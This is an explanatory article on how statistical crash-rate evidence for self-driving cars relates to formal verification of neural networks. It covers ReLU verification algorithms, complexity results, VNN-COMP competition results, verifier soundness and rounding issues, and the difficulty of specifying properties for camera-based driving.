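# Statistical safety evidence for self-driving cars and the formal verification of neural networks

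## What a proof claims and what an accident rate claims

In a self-driving car, a computer system steers, accelerates, brakes and watches the road in place of a person. Engineers and regulators call it an automated driving system. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports about these systems. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The order uses a scale of driving automation from the engineering society SAE. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. At Level 4, the system does all the driving in certain circumstances, and anyone on board is a passenger. Those circumstances are called the system's operational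 design domain, and they include the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its maker intends it to work. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs a Level 4 service in several American cities.

Much of the software in self-driving cars consists of neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. There are two ways to argue that such a car is safe. One is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The other is to count crashes, divide by the miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers.

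### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function. A list of numbers goes in (for a camera image, the brightness of every pixel) and another list comes out. In between lie layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by coefficients, the weights, adds up the products and passes every sum through a simple unit. The commonest unit in verified networks is the ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Fast and Complete* (2020), a paper on verification methods, writes the whole construction in one repeated step. With g₀ = x for the input, layer i computes

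hᵢ = Wᵢ gᵢ₋₁ and gᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ),

where Wᵢ is the table of weights for that layer, and the last h is the output. (Real networks also add a constant to each sum, which the paper leaves out for simplicity.) Training is the procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. No engineer chooses them one at a time.

A toy network with a single ReLU will be useful below. It turns the gap d to the car ahead, in metres, into a braking command in metres per second squared:

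f(d) = 0.2 × ReLU(30 − d).

At a gap of 40 metres, the sum is −10, so the ReLU outputs zero and the car does not brake. At 10 metres, the car brakes at 4.

### Where networks sit in a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any module may contain a neural network, and perception usually does.

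The alternative is to train one network to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. NVIDIA showed in 2016 that a network could learn to steer from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway driving. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in 2024, in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software.

The label "end-to-end" covers more than that example suggests. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), direct camera-to-steering control is only its narrowest sense, and many designs called end-to-end keep distinct internal parts and train them together around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's design is also a hybrid. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging)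 data for fast reactions, a second interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai argues that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the rival designs as much more alike than he suggests.

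A driving system's architecture determines which quantities a proof can refer to. A modular or hybrid system produces intermediate outputs, such as a pedestrian detected at 12 metres, so one can require that the planned path keep clear of that point. Waymo gives this as a reason for keeping explicit objects in its model. In a pure camera-to-steering network, a property can refer only to the input pixels and the output steering angle.

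### Why tracing code to requirements does not carry over

The standard method for assuring critical software is much older than machine-learned driving. Engineers write down what the program must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) calls the engineering of safety-critical systems a mature practice and names the standards behind it, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for airborne software.

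If a hand-written program must stop the car at a red light, a reviewer can find the branch that tests the colour of the light and read what happens next. A trained network has no such branch. Its behaviour comes from a great many weights together, each of which also contributes to other behaviour, and retraining can change all of them at once. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a neuron or layer lacks the clear meaning that a variable or statement has in a program. Testers have tried to adapt the measure of how much of a program a test suite exercises by counting how many neurons the suite activates, but that count may have nothing to do with the property that matters.

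Often the requirement is also missing. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels depict a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network to recognize one. Bensalem and colleagues quote a slogan for this, "data is the new specification". They allow that a requirement for object detection is fairly easy to state as a maximum error rate, but that requirement is statistical, and no line of code will satisfy it. They add that assessors of conventional critical software can consider it possible that a program has no faults, whereas failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to believe this of them.

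An assessor can no longer trace requirements to code, but can still treat the network as a mathematical object and prove properties of it, or treat the whole car as a closed box and count outcomes such as accidents.

### The two claims side by side

A proof about a neural network f shows that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P. The exact statement of X and P is called the specification. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) defines a complete verifier as one that always proves the property if it holds and otherwise returns a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks P.

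For the toy network, let X be all gaps from 0 to 10 metres and let P be "brakes at 4 or more". Over that range, 30 − d lies between 20 and 30. Because it is always positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output lies between 4 and 6. This proves P for all of the infinitely many gaps in X, including those no test driver will ever try. For a network with many thousands of ReLUs, the same reasoning has to allow for each one being on or off, and the computation required grows steeply. Much of the research therefore concerns a more limited property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input.

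The statistical claim is that, in driving like the driving sampled, crashes occur at a rate below r per million miles, with a stated level of confidence. Dividing by miles makes fleets of different sizes comparable. Suppose a fleet has 12 crashes in 4 million miles, an observed rate of 3 per million. If crashes arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.2 per million. The method used to calculate this interval produces ranges that contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions. If human drivers on the same roads crash 4 times per million miles, this human benchmark falls inside the interval, so the record does not yet show that the fleet is safer. Real records can be far longer. Waymo reports on its public safety page 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles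 against a benchmark of 3.77.

A formula that Bensalem and colleagues use for the error of a network brings out how the claims relate. Adapted to driving, it reads

failure rate = Σ fail(x) × p(x),

where the sum runs over all situations x, fail(x) is 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it does not, and p(x) is the probability of meeting it. Reliability engineers call p the operational profile. A proof shows that fail(x) is 0 for each x in X, however common or rare x may be. A crash statistic estimates the whole sum, for one particular p, without showing which situations contributed to it.

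### What each claim is conditional on

The toy proof is correct, but it does not protect against a bad sensor. If the true gap is 8 metres and the sensor reports 40, the network does not brake. The theorem still holds because it is about the number the network receives, not the actual distance on the road.

A proof about the road must cover the closed loop, in which the network's outputs change the vehicle and its surroundings, and these produce the network's next inputs. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The camera takes an image, a network estimates the aircraft's position from it, a controller issues a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The property to be proved is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, or |cte|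 ≤ d, where cte is the distance from the centre line and d is the permitted limit. The proof needs a mathematical model of every part of the loop, including the camera and whatever may appear in front of it. Some methods in the survey replace the camera and network with a table of how often the network errs, which researchers measure on a sample of images. Such a proof depends on the sample accurately reflecting operating conditions, which is also the chief weakness of a statistic.

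Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, who advocate formal methods, write in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2021) that verification can guarantee safety only within a specified operational design domain, and only if the models are faithful to the real system. Their own tests illustrate the second condition. They ran the same pedestrian scenarios in a simulator and then on a test track, with a real automated car and a robotic dummy. The car's behaviour was broadly similar in both, but its paths differed significantly.

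A crash rate measures the entire car on real streets, with dirty lenses and impatient drivers included, so it requires none of this modelling, and nobody has to define a pedestrian first. But the sample must resemble the driving to which people apply the result. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas, from Phoenix to Atlanta, and excludes freeways, so it supports no conclusion about a snowbound city. The count also depends on the definition of a crash. NHTSA's order counts any physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death, whereas the police never hear about many minor collisions involving human drivers. The rate also describes the software that drove those miles, and the car may run different software today.

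### Why neither claim implies the other

Suppose a car is proven never to enter a junction while its perception module reports a red light. It may still hit the vehicle ahead, drift into a cyclist, or misread the light. Other road users may also hit it, even when it is stationary, and Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The proof would determine the crash rate only if P were "does not crash" and X contained every situation the car will ever meet, and no one knows how to write down such an X.

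Conversely, suppose a car always drives into a lorry lying on its side across the lane, a situation that arises once in 10 million miles. This fault adds 0.1 crashes per million miles. If the car otherwise crashes 0.9 times per million miles, its total rate is 1.0, a quarter of a human benchmark of 4, and the claim that it crashes less often than people do is true. If such situations occur at random, a fleet has roughly a 37% chance of not meeting one in its first 10 million miles. Over 200 million miles, it should meet about twenty and hit them all. A single simulated test or an attempted proof could have exposed the fault at the start, but only if somebody had thought of overturned lorries.

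Bensalem and colleagues describe two views of safety. On the "binary" view, making a system safe means establishing the boundary within which it behaves correctly and operating it there. They favour the "probabilistic" view for complex systems with learned parts, where no one can draw that boundary precisely and safety has to be expressed in measured probabilities. They propose a statistical guarantee that the error lies below a small number ε with confidence above 1 − δ. They concede that this is weaker than a deterministic guarantee, and it holds only for the distribution of inputs in operation. Their argument seems right about the car as a whole, but it is weaker against proofs about a part whose inputs someone can specify, such as a check on planned trajectories.

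Both kinds of evidence can go into a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules built its regulation on driverless systems around the safety case. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness by its safety case. Developers have little choice but to judge readiness before they have a driverless crash rate, since that rate doesn't exist until the cars have driven without a driver.

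## Why verifying a neural network gets harder as the network grows

The toy braking network was easy to verify because its single ReLU stayed on for every gap in the range, which left one straight line to check. If the range ran to 60 metres instead of 10, the ReLU would switch off at 30 metres and the proof would have to cover two straight pieces. Each additional ReLU that can switch may double the number of pieces, and verification algorithms differ mostly in how many pieces they can skip.

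A slightly larger network shows the algorithms at work. Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − 2b.

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. It is true because y stays at 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A plot of y shows this, but nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) has to prove the bound by calculation.

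A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it always eventually ends with a proof or a counterexample. Some sound verifiers are incomplete. Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a proof from such a verifier is as good as any other, but when it fails to prove a property, the user cannot tell whether the property is false or the method is too coarse.

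### Exact encoding for a solver

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides whether a set of formulas mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution. To use one, an engineer writes down the network together with the opposite of the property, here y > 0.6. If no x satisfies all the formulas at once, the property holds. If some x does, it is a counterexample. The weighted sums are linear equations, which standard linear programming handles easily. The ReLUs cause the trouble, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, because each one adds an either-or:

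either x ≥ 0 and a = x, or x ≤ 0 and a = 0.

The most direct method is to try every combination of on and off ReLUs. With both off, y is 0. With only a on, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and y equals x, so y is at most 0.5. With both on, x is at least 0.5 and y equals 1 − x, so y is at most 0.5. b cannot be on alone, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. No case allows y > 0.6, which completes the proof.

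*Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), delays splitting ReLUs into on and off cases for as long as possible. Its solver extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method of linear programming. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, the solver allows a ReLU's output not to match its input and repairs the mismatch later. In the example, the linear equations alone permit x = 0, a = 0.7 and b = 0, which makes y = 0.7. But ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.7. Raising x to 0.7 repairs a but breaks b, which should now be 0.2. Setting b to 0.2 lowers y to 0.3, which no longer exceeds 0.6. If the repairs keep failing, the solver splits a ReLU into its two cases, which guarantees that it eventually finishes. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex as its verifier, calls it sound and complete and says the lazy treatment of ReLUs lets it ignore many of their constraints altogether. Katz and colleagues reported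 that it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact encoding. It gives each ReLU a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ δ, a ≤ x + 1 − δ.

The constraints force a = x when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible y. It starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, because that turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The answer is y = 0.75 with δ = 0.75, which doesn't correspond to any real state of the network because a ReLU is either on or off. So the solver has to solve the problem again with δ fixed at 0, and then with δ fixed at 1.

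### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is faster than exact verification methods but less precise. It goes through the network layer by layer and computes a range for each unit that is guaranteed to contain every value the unit can take.

The simplest version uses intervals. Since x runs from −1 to 1, a lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 runs from −1.5 to 0.5, b lies between 0 and 0.5. Within these ranges, y is largest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives y ≤ 1. This is sound but too loose to prove a bound of 0.6. No input gives both a = 1 and b = 0, because a = 1 requires x = 1, which makes b = 0.5. The interval method includes this impossible case because it bounds a and b separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

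Linear bounds remember some of it. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output lies below the line that joins the two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For a, this gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2. The output also lies above any line αz with α between 0 and 1, so b ≥ α(x − 0.5). Putting the two together,

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

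The upper bound on y depends on the slope α. It is 1 when α = 0, 3 when α = 1, and 0.75 when α = 1/4, where the terms in x cancel. The method in *Fast and Complete*, known as α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically, using much the same kind of optimization that trains a network. But no slope gives a bound lower than 0.75 in this example, so the proof of a true property fails again.

A ReLU causes this looseness only when it is undecided, meaning that its input range includes both negative and positive numbers. If the range lies on one side of zero, the ReLU acts as a straight line and the bound on it is exact. Errors compound in a deep network because a loose range in one layer widens the ranges in the next. This leaves more ReLUs there undecided, and each adds more looseness.

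### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bound propagation with case splitting. The verifier first computes a bound over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two, either on an undecided ReLU or on one of the input ranges. It then bounds each half, drops every part whose bound is good enough, and keeps splitting the rest. For ReLU networks the procedure is complete, since after enough splits no undecided ReLU remains and the bounds become exact.

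In the example, one cut at x = 0 is enough. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and y is 0. For x ≥ 0, a equals x exactly, and the slope α = 1/2 for b gives

y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

On both halves, y stays below 0.6, which proves the property. This took two cases instead of the direct method's four because b being on and b being off did not need separate cases. Intervals would still have given y ≤ 1 on the right-hand half and would have needed several more cuts. Tighter bounds take more computation but reduce the number of cuts, and verifier design is largely a matter of balancing the two.

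Branch and bound is not guaranteed to save work. With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. For n = 300, this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a computer checking a billion patterns a second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all. Branch and bound is practical only when the bounds rule out nearly all of these patterns in large groups.

### What the complexity theorems imply

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even with a single hidden layer.

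NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The search for a counterexample belongs to it, because once someone supplies the right on-off pattern, linear programming does the rest. It is also as hard as anything in NP, because a network can encode a logical formula. Take the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

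outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. To force an input to be 0 or 1, one can add the term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. An input that makes all these terms zero solves the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every problem in NP, and few computer scientists believe that such an algorithm exists.

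The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so it does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify, or that the difficulty depends on the number of parameters. The annual verification competition VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode logical formulas of 2 to 100 variables in a similar way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that three tools solved all 100, while another solved only 18. Formulas of that size are small for modern solvers, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows how much the difficulty depends on the instance and the tool.

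The theorem doesn't apply to incomplete methods, because they are allowed to fail, but these methods have a different limit. The triangle formed by the upper line and the two lower lines (0 and z) is the tightest convex shape that encloses a single ReLU, and no computation with it can rule out y = 0.75 in the example. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) computed the best bounds that such neuron-by-neuron relaxations can give for trained image classifiers. Even these bounds left much of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could refute. To do better, a verifier must either split cases or add constraints that tie several neurons together. In the example, the single constraint a − 2b ≤ 0.5 would be enough, though finding such constraints in a large network takes a lot of computation.

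### The aircraft-collision networks

The field's classic success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks to choose turn advisories. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, passes them through 300 ReLUs in six layers, and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

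Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, each question had a 116-second limit, and three tools answered all 186. Part of that improvement comes from hardware, and much of the rest comes from better bounds and splitting.

This literature counts a case as "solved" whether a tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47. These counterexamples are useful for aircraft safety because each one is a concrete situation that an engineer can examine.

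With 300 ReLUs, each network has 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns, so why was the task feasible at all? Much of the explanation lies in the five inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer cuts the input space with a flat boundary, and n such cuts in d dimensions produce at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two cuts on a line give three regions, which is why one of the four patterns in the small example never occurred. For a layer of 50 ReLUs on five inputs, the formula gives about 2.4 million regions, against 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, conceivable patterns. Splitting the input ranges also works well in five dimensions and badly in five thousand.

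### What the competition shows

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Teams submit tools, researchers propose networks and properties, and the organizers run the tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. In 2025 teams could choose from three machines. One had 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two had fewer cores and a graphics processor with 16 or 24 GB of memory. Whoever proposed a benchmark (a set of related questions) set the time limit for each question, within a nominal total of six hours per benchmark. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a time-out scored zero.

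Eight teams entered, one withdrew, and the organizers ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. Another nine benchmarks, which fewer than half the teams had voted to include, formed an extended track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT came second. It uses a technique from logic solvers, learning a new constraint from every dead end in its search. PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum, which took the next four places, mostly track geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. SobolBox, in last place, samples inputs and offers no guarantee of soundness.

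The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however much it leaves unsolved, so the counts of answers are more informative than the scores. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular questions, or 95%, and 123 of the 124 it left open came from three image-classification benchmarks. The table gives its results on some of the smallest and largest networks in both tracks.

| Benchmark and property | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open | Share solved |
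|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu: collision advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| ViT: local robustness, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs: local robustness | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100: local robustness | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 64.5% |
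| TinyImageNet: local robustness | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 87.5% |
| cGAN: generated car image matches its stated distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16: local robustness | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The drone controller is the smallest network apart from some artificial test networks, and no other tool solved any of its 80 questions. VGGNet-16, a well-known image classifier, is the largest. Of the 18 questions about it, the tool nnenum solved 15, PyRAT solved 14, and NNV solved one.

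The traffic-sign row is the closest to driving. Its networks classify German road signs into 43 classes. For each of three networks, the proposers picked three images and five sizes of pixel change, which gave 45 robustness properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of them and proved none. The solved share of 95.6% is a good result for the verifier, but every property it solved showed that a network was not robust.

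*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, which was larger in most respects. It ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks and had six more benchmarks in the extended track, including a new one on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular benchmarks, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second. The largest network was still VGGNet-16, which had been in the competition since 2022.

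The 2026 results also show roughly how much branching adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without branching. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in only 17 of the benchmarks.

### The distance to networks that drive

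In 2022, Eramo and colleagues wanted to verify an electronic rear-view mirror that would detect objects with YOLO, a popular detection network. The latest version of YOLO had 109 convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across an image), while the networks in the 2021 competition had 11. Eramo and colleagues concluded that the verification tools fell far short of what they needed, and proposed shrinking the network, storing its weights at lower precision, or verifying only part of it.

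The competition has since gained a YOLO benchmark, but its proposers replaced the main body of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the image to 52 by 52 pixels. A verifier must prove that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after small changes to the pixels. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases.

Published driving networks vary enormously in size. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network had about 250,000 parameters and took images of 200 by 66 pixels, so it was smaller than most of the image classifiers in the table. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an open driving model from early 2026, has 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as VGGNet-16. At four bytes each, these parameters would fill 40 GB, more than the graphics memory of any machine in the competition, and a verifier would need additional memory for its bounds. Companies that run driverless fleets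 seldom publish the sizes of the networks in their cars.

The inputs have grown too. The mirror project used four cameras of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and one colour image from such a camera contains about 6.2 million numbers. VGGNet-16 takes 150,528 numbers as input. A Collins Aerospace benchmark is closer to the size of a camera image, with 1.2 million inputs, but it has only six verification problems, and the two tools that solved them in 2025 found a counterexample for every one.

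### Whether size is really the obstacle

A model with 10 billion parameters is too large for today's complete verifiers. Below that scale, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the table, the tool solved every question about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but fewer than two-thirds of those about transformers with about 70,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because the transformer benchmark excluded questions that simple bound propagation could already answer and allowed only 100 seconds per question, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet-16. Even so, the lower success rate on networks nearly 2,000 times smaller needs an explanation.

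How hard a network is to verify depends partly on its number of inputs. The cGAN networks generate an image of a vehicle at a given distance and then estimate the distance from the image. The largest has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary, and three tools settled all 21 questions. In another benchmark, networks with up to 67 million parameters have two inputs, and five tools settled every question about them.

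The range of inputs to be checked matters as much as the size of the network. In some of the VGGNet-16 questions, only a single pixel can change. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier for indoor robots keeps its answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 questions, on networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, which is less than a car's camera shakes when the engine is idling.

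Both factors affect the difficulty of verification by changing how many ReLUs are undecided. For example, a unit in a fully connected layer might add up 3,072 pixel values with weights of size 0.05. If every pixel can move up or down by 1/255 of its full range, the interval for the sum is about 1.2 wide, which is easily enough to straddle zero. If only three pixels can move, the interval is about 0.001 wide, and nearly every such ReLU is decided from the start.

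Rewriting a network can make it harder to verify without changing what it computes. A unit that outputs its input x unchanged adds no difficulty, but x also equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which contains two undecided ReLUs whenever x can take either sign. The Relusplitter benchmark uses this idea to replace stable units with undecided ones in older questions, including some from ACAS Xu. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the modified questions and nnenum solved 11%. nnenum had solved all the original ACAS Xu questions, but the benchmark also includes image questions that it might have failed anyway.

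Training for verifiability, also called certified training, makes a network easier to verify but usually less accurate. Engineers run bound propagation while the network learns and penalize it when the bounds are too loose to guarantee the right answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained this way. The organizers tested each classifier with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a proof of local robustness.

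On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a seven-layer network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The verifier timed out on 6.6%. A wider version of the same network classified 85.4% correctly, but time-outs rose to 14.3% and certified accuracy fell to 60.3%. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of the images, and the extra width made no difference. But these networks classified only about 57% of the images correctly, which is too low for driving, and had a certified accuracy of about 35%.

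The computation a proof needs depends on how many ReLUs remain undecided over the chosen input set and how tightly the method can bound them. Other things being equal, larger networks and wider input sets leave more ReLUs undecided. The networks that drive cars are hard to verify because they are large, take millions of inputs and are trained for accuracy rather than ease of verification. A smaller network would take less computation to verify, but someone would still have to specify which camera images the proof should cover.

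### Wrong answers and rounding

A proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, and verifiers have bugs. To catch these bugs, the 2025 competition included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT reported 12 false proofs and CORA reported 18.

The CIFAR-100 results contain a similar case. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties and left the other ten undecided, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. If these counterexamples are genuine, at least 19 of NNV's proofs are wrong, possibly because one of its methods offers only probabilistic guarantees.

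Whether a tool lost points for such errors depended on how the scoring treated rounding. Verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, because each sum rounds back to 100, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Different processors add in different orders, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore published results under two rules. They counted 62 wrong answers across all tools when a counterexample had to work exactly on the organizers' machine, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, with 437 of those from SobolBox. NeuralSAT's and CORA's false proofs on the 50 trick questions earned points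 under the strict rule and penalties under the tolerant one.

The 2026 rules are more careful about counterexamples. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organizers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a rival that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and concede that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details. They recorded one wrong answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a newcomer. They recorded none for Vibecheck, the tool produced with an AI assistant. Agate's author blamed a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The counts include counterexamples that failed when the organizers replayed them, so not every wrong answer is a false proof.

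Rounding weakens a safety argument because a theorem about the network as a function of real numbers does not quite apply to the program that runs in the car. Some tools, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, account for rounding, which makes their bounds slightly looser. The organizers' long-term goal is for every tool to output its full proof so that a much simpler program can check it. This would catch most bugs in the search, but a checker that works with exact numbers would still miss the rounding.

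## What would have to be proved about a car that drives by camera

Even with a verifier that could prove or refute any property of any network within a second and without error, an engineer would still have to write the specification, which consists of a set X of inputs and a property P of the outputs. For the aircraft-collision networks this took a few lines, because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody knows how to write it for a car that drives by camera, because no formula picks out the images that show a pedestrian. The images also depend on the car's earlier decisions and on what other people on the road do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scalability and the narrow range of properties that engineers can express among the current challenges in verifying networks.

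### What robustness around sample images leaves out

An engineer would like to prove that if an image shows a pedestrian in the lane, the network reports one. "The network reports a pedestrian" is easy to formalize because it concerns one output. Formalizing "the image shows a pedestrian in the lane" requires a condition on pixel values that no one has. Such a condition could itself be used to detect pedestrians, so the car would not need the network.

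Dropping the condition and letting X contain every possible image doesn't work either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verification over every possible image always produces counterexamples, which experts reject because they lack texture or are otherwise too unlike a road.

Most researchers therefore start from sample images and prove local robustness around each one. For a sample x₀ and a limit ε, X is the set of images x with

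|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Nobody has to define a pedestrian, because the sample stands in for the definition.

One such proof covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. If each pixel may change by up to two levels, a robustness proof covers at most 5¹²⁸ of them, or about 10⁸⁹. Most of the images left out are meaningless noise, but others show the same pedestrian in another coat or two metres further away. Each of those images would need a sample of its own, and no one can tell when there are enough samples.

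Real changes to an image also fit poorly into a set defined by how far each pixel may change. If the light fades by a tenth, a white pixel drops by about 25 levels, while the image classifiers in the previous section were trained for changes of 2 or 8. If the camera shifts sideways by the width of one pixel, some pixels along a sharp black-and-white edge change by all 255 levels, though a person would notice nothing. Raising ε to 255 to include the shift would admit every possible image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that pixel limits miss the low-dimensional structure of many real effects. A shift or a rotation alters thousands of pixels but has only one or two parameters. They vary those parameters instead of the pixels, and construct a map from the vehicle's state to its possible images that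 a verifier can bound. The approach suits camera movements, but rain is harder because one or two parameters cannot describe drops on the lens, spray and reflections from wet asphalt.

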